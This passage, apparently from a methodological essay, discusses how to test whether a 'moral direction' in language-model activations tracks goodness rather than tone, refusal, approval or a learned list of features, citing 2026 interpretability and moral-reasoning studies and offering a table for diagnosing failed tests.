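x′ = x − (cov(x, z) / var(z)) × (z − average z)

The formula subtracts from each number in the activation the part that *z* linearly predicts. But if most of the pleasant texts also describe good acts, *z* predicts goodness too, and the formula removes some of the information about goodness along with the pleasantness. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a related method, SPLINCE, that protects the connection between the activations and a second label. For a moral direction, that label would be a verdict on each scenario, which the test was designed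 to avoid. The same paper warns that nonlinear predictors may still recover a property after linear removal, and that two groups with equal average scores can differ in how their members rank.

The tester should treat harmfulness and refusal as separate possible explanations for a pass. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that steering along a harmfulness direction can make models interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to make them refuse without reversing their judgement of whether the instructions are harmful.

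Refusal also seems to be distinct from moral judgement. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the directions for refusal and moral judgement just before the model's reply. The cosine between them was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in a Llama model and 0.32 in a Qwen model. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 lowered its refusal rate from 25% to zero and hardly changed its moral judgements. Refusal is therefore an unlikely explanation for a pass in OLMo-3, but it is harder to rule out in the Llama model, whose refusals seemed to depend on broad moral content and not just on harm.

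The comparison with random directions in the fourth step matters most at that position, because activations there varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. OLMo-3 had 14.7, so removing six random directions would remove roughly 6/14.7, or 41%, of the squared length of any other direction. Without the comparison, a tester could attribute to the rivals a loss that removing any six directions would have caused. Positions within the text had at least twice as many effective dimensions, which is another reason to read the score there.

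Steering cannot replace the removal test, because steering along a rival direction may change the model's answers just as much. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) therefore compares each steering vector with the matching vector for a competing framework on the same score. A tester could compare the moral direction with the direction for tone in the same way.

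### Deriving the direction from intent and testing it on consent

The second follow-up is the fairer transfer test suggested earlier, from pairs about one feature to pairs about another. It checks whether a direction tracks something that different moral features share.

The tester starts with pairs about intent, such as those that change whether Anna believed the dose was double or normal. For each pair, the tester subtracts the activation for the guilty version from the activation for the innocent one, then averages the differences to get a direction. The tester then scores consent pairs from other scenarios on this direction and compares the shifts with those on a direction derived from consent pairs, which show the largest response to expect.

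Suppose activations had three axes, for goodness, intent and consent. Making Anna innocent changes the activation by (1, 1, 0), and adding consent changes it by (1, 0, 1). The direction from the intent pairs is (1, 1, 0), which gives a shift of 2 for intent and 1 for consent. If the model had no axis for goodness, the two changes would be (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the shift for consent would be zero. A direction that detects only intent therefore fails when tested on consent, while one that contains goodness should respond less to consent than to intent.

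For directions made by averaging differences, the intent direction's response to consent, as a fraction of the best possible response, equals the cosine between the intent and consent directions. This is 0.5 in the example. Reblitz-Richardson found an average cosine of 0.26 between directions for six moral concerns, which suggests that the real figure could be lower, although those directions came from a different contrast. That study also did not rule out that the shared component is general emotional salience rather than anything moral.

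The tester only has to judge that innocence and consent should move the score in the same direction. The two sets of pairs should also share no words that could help produce a pass. The earlier scenario about Anna meets this condition because its edits to belief and consent swap the same two words in opposite directions.

Transfer to new wording is a much easier test than transfer to a new feature. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models move through a maze where a strong wind carried them onto a reward or a punishment. They measured how often a direction for good outcomes scored a good outcome above a bad one, and how much of its advantage over chance (50%) remained in a new setting. When the direction came from numerical reports such as "+15" and the test used sentences, at least 87% of the advantage remained in every model.

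But when the direction came from runs with advance warning of the wind and the test used runs without it, only 24% to 55% survived, even though both kinds of run reported the outcome in the same way. In the worst case, the success rate fell from 83% to 58%, a surviving fraction of (58 − 50)/(83 − 50) = 0.24. A direction can be robust to wording and still depend on circumstances other than the one it is named for.

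Directions for the other properties in the table could also pass the transfer test. Blame, for instance, is lower both when Anna is innocent and when the patient consents, so a direction for blame would transfer too. The tester should therefore remove the directions for these other properties before testing transfer.

### A learned list, or a model of public opinion

A direction that passes both follow-ups may still reflect a learned list of features. From many discussions of right and wrong, a model could learn that malice, injury and coercion count against an act and that consent counts in its favour, and add these up without understanding why they matter. A direction based on such a list would transfer from intent to consent if every feature on the list shifted activations the same way. It would probably fail in cases where a feature matters less than usual, such as the lack of consent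 when someone pulls a toddler out of the road, unless the list also included these exceptions.

The direction could also accurately model what people approve of. The pair about Marta does not rule this out, because it changes only what her neighbours think, and the writers of the training text would mostly side with her. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes earlier work by Schramowski and colleagues in which a moral direction agreed well with people's ratings of how socially acceptable various phrases were. Yu and colleagues also report that their directions align with human moral perceptions. We would expect both results whether the directions represented goodness or approval.

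A tester could separate the two only by using cases in which most people are wrong. Choosing those cases requires a moral judgement that most people reject, so the result would persuade only those who already agreed with the tester.

### The facsimile problem

In a February 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues warned that a model may reproduce moral judgements without the reasoning behind them, which they call the facsimile problem. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of co-author Joshua May's university, they distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Models can perform well without this competence partly because they have memorised published test questions.

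They recommend asking models questions they have not seen before and varying a range of relevant and irrelevant details in each. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, whereas it makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. This is close to a minimal-pair test of a model's answers, so a pass is the kind of evidence they ask for if the scenarios are new.

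A pass on an internal direction meets their standard only if the model also uses the direction to reach its answer. This needs its own test because, as Li and colleagues show, a direction can influence a model's behaviour without the model depending on it. Pushing activations along their direction changed 3.8% of one model's moves, while comparison directions changed at most 1%. The model also moved differently after a warning of a good outcome than after a warning of a bad one, but removing the direction left this difference almost intact (0.303, compared with 0.313 before).

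Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are more optimistic. They re-examined MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas, each with a list of points that philosophers said a good analysis should cover. Models' open-ended answers had covered only about 60% to 75% of these points. When Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the lists themselves, three leading models captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, and four small models captured 81% to 86%.

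They also argue that many of the philosophers' points were too specific. After GPT-5.4 made 44% of them more general, the average score of 13 models' original answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3. A more general point is easier to satisfy, so some rise was to be expected.

If Zhu and Lazar are right, most models already represent the features that a minimal-pair test changes. That makes a pass less surprising, and a failure is more likely to come from the pairs or the direction than from the model. But a model that had learned a list of considerations would also write down the right ones. Llama 3.2 3B captured 81% of the philosophers' points, but it also became 30 percentage points less likely to choose the moral action when Shaw and colleagues put an unpleasant story before the scenario. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results do not settle whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

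Minimal pairs also make the relevant features easy to find, since each has its own short sentence. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 studies of models' ethical competence and found that the vast majority used scenarios that highlight what matters morally. A direction that responds to "The patient refused" may not respond when the refusal is one remark in a ten-page medical record, so a pass on short scenarios is weak evidence about such cases.

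### When a direction fails

A test can fail because of a problem with the pairs, the direction or the model. If the score stays the same when the patient withdraws consent, for example, three questions help to locate the problem.

| Do readers notice the change? | Does the model state the fact correctly? | Does the model's verdict change? | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | The pair |
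| Yes | No | – | The model, which missed the fact |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The direction |
| Yes | Yes | No | Probably the model, which gives the fact no moral weight |

The tester can measure the verdict by the margin between "yes" and "no" described earlier. The last row is the least certain, because the model may represent the moral difference internally without expressing it. Before attributing the failure to the model, the tester should derive a new direction from other consent pairs and check whether that direction responds in new scenarios. If it does, the model at least represents the fact of consent. If the new direction also responds to pairs about intent, the model may represent the moral difference too, in which case the original direction missed it.

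A new direction has to predict behaviour clearly better than chance to be strong evidence. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a direction that predicted a model's behaviour significantly better than chance, with a score of 0.632, but removing it did not change the behaviour. Removing a direction that scored 0.710 also had no effect. Only removing one that scored 0.778 made a difference, a small one of 4.8 percentage points.

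If changing only the name changes the score, the tester should check whether the model's verdict changes too. If it does, the direction may be accurately measuring the judgement of a biased model, and replacing the direction will not help. If the verdict stays the same, the direction probably reflects information about names that the model doesn't use in its judgement.

A sound direction can still score poorly because of the test texts. Shi retrained the probe for the type of question four times, leaving out one source of scenarios each time. The probes correctly classified 90% to 100% of the questions from three of the sources, but only 52% from the fourth, in which both types of question began with the same words. Yet the direction trained without the fourth source was similar to the direction trained on all four, with a cosine of 0.835.

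A tester can find which sentence caused an unexpected score by swapping sentences between the two versions one at a time. Li and colleagues did this with records of the maze. After the wind had blown, swapping the earlier warning for the opposite one slightly more than cancelled the gap between good and bad outcomes. Swapping the sentence about where the wind had carried the model closed only 18% of the gap, so the direction was responding mainly to the warning. Similarly, a tester might find that a supposed response to consent comes from the sentence about the patient's screams.
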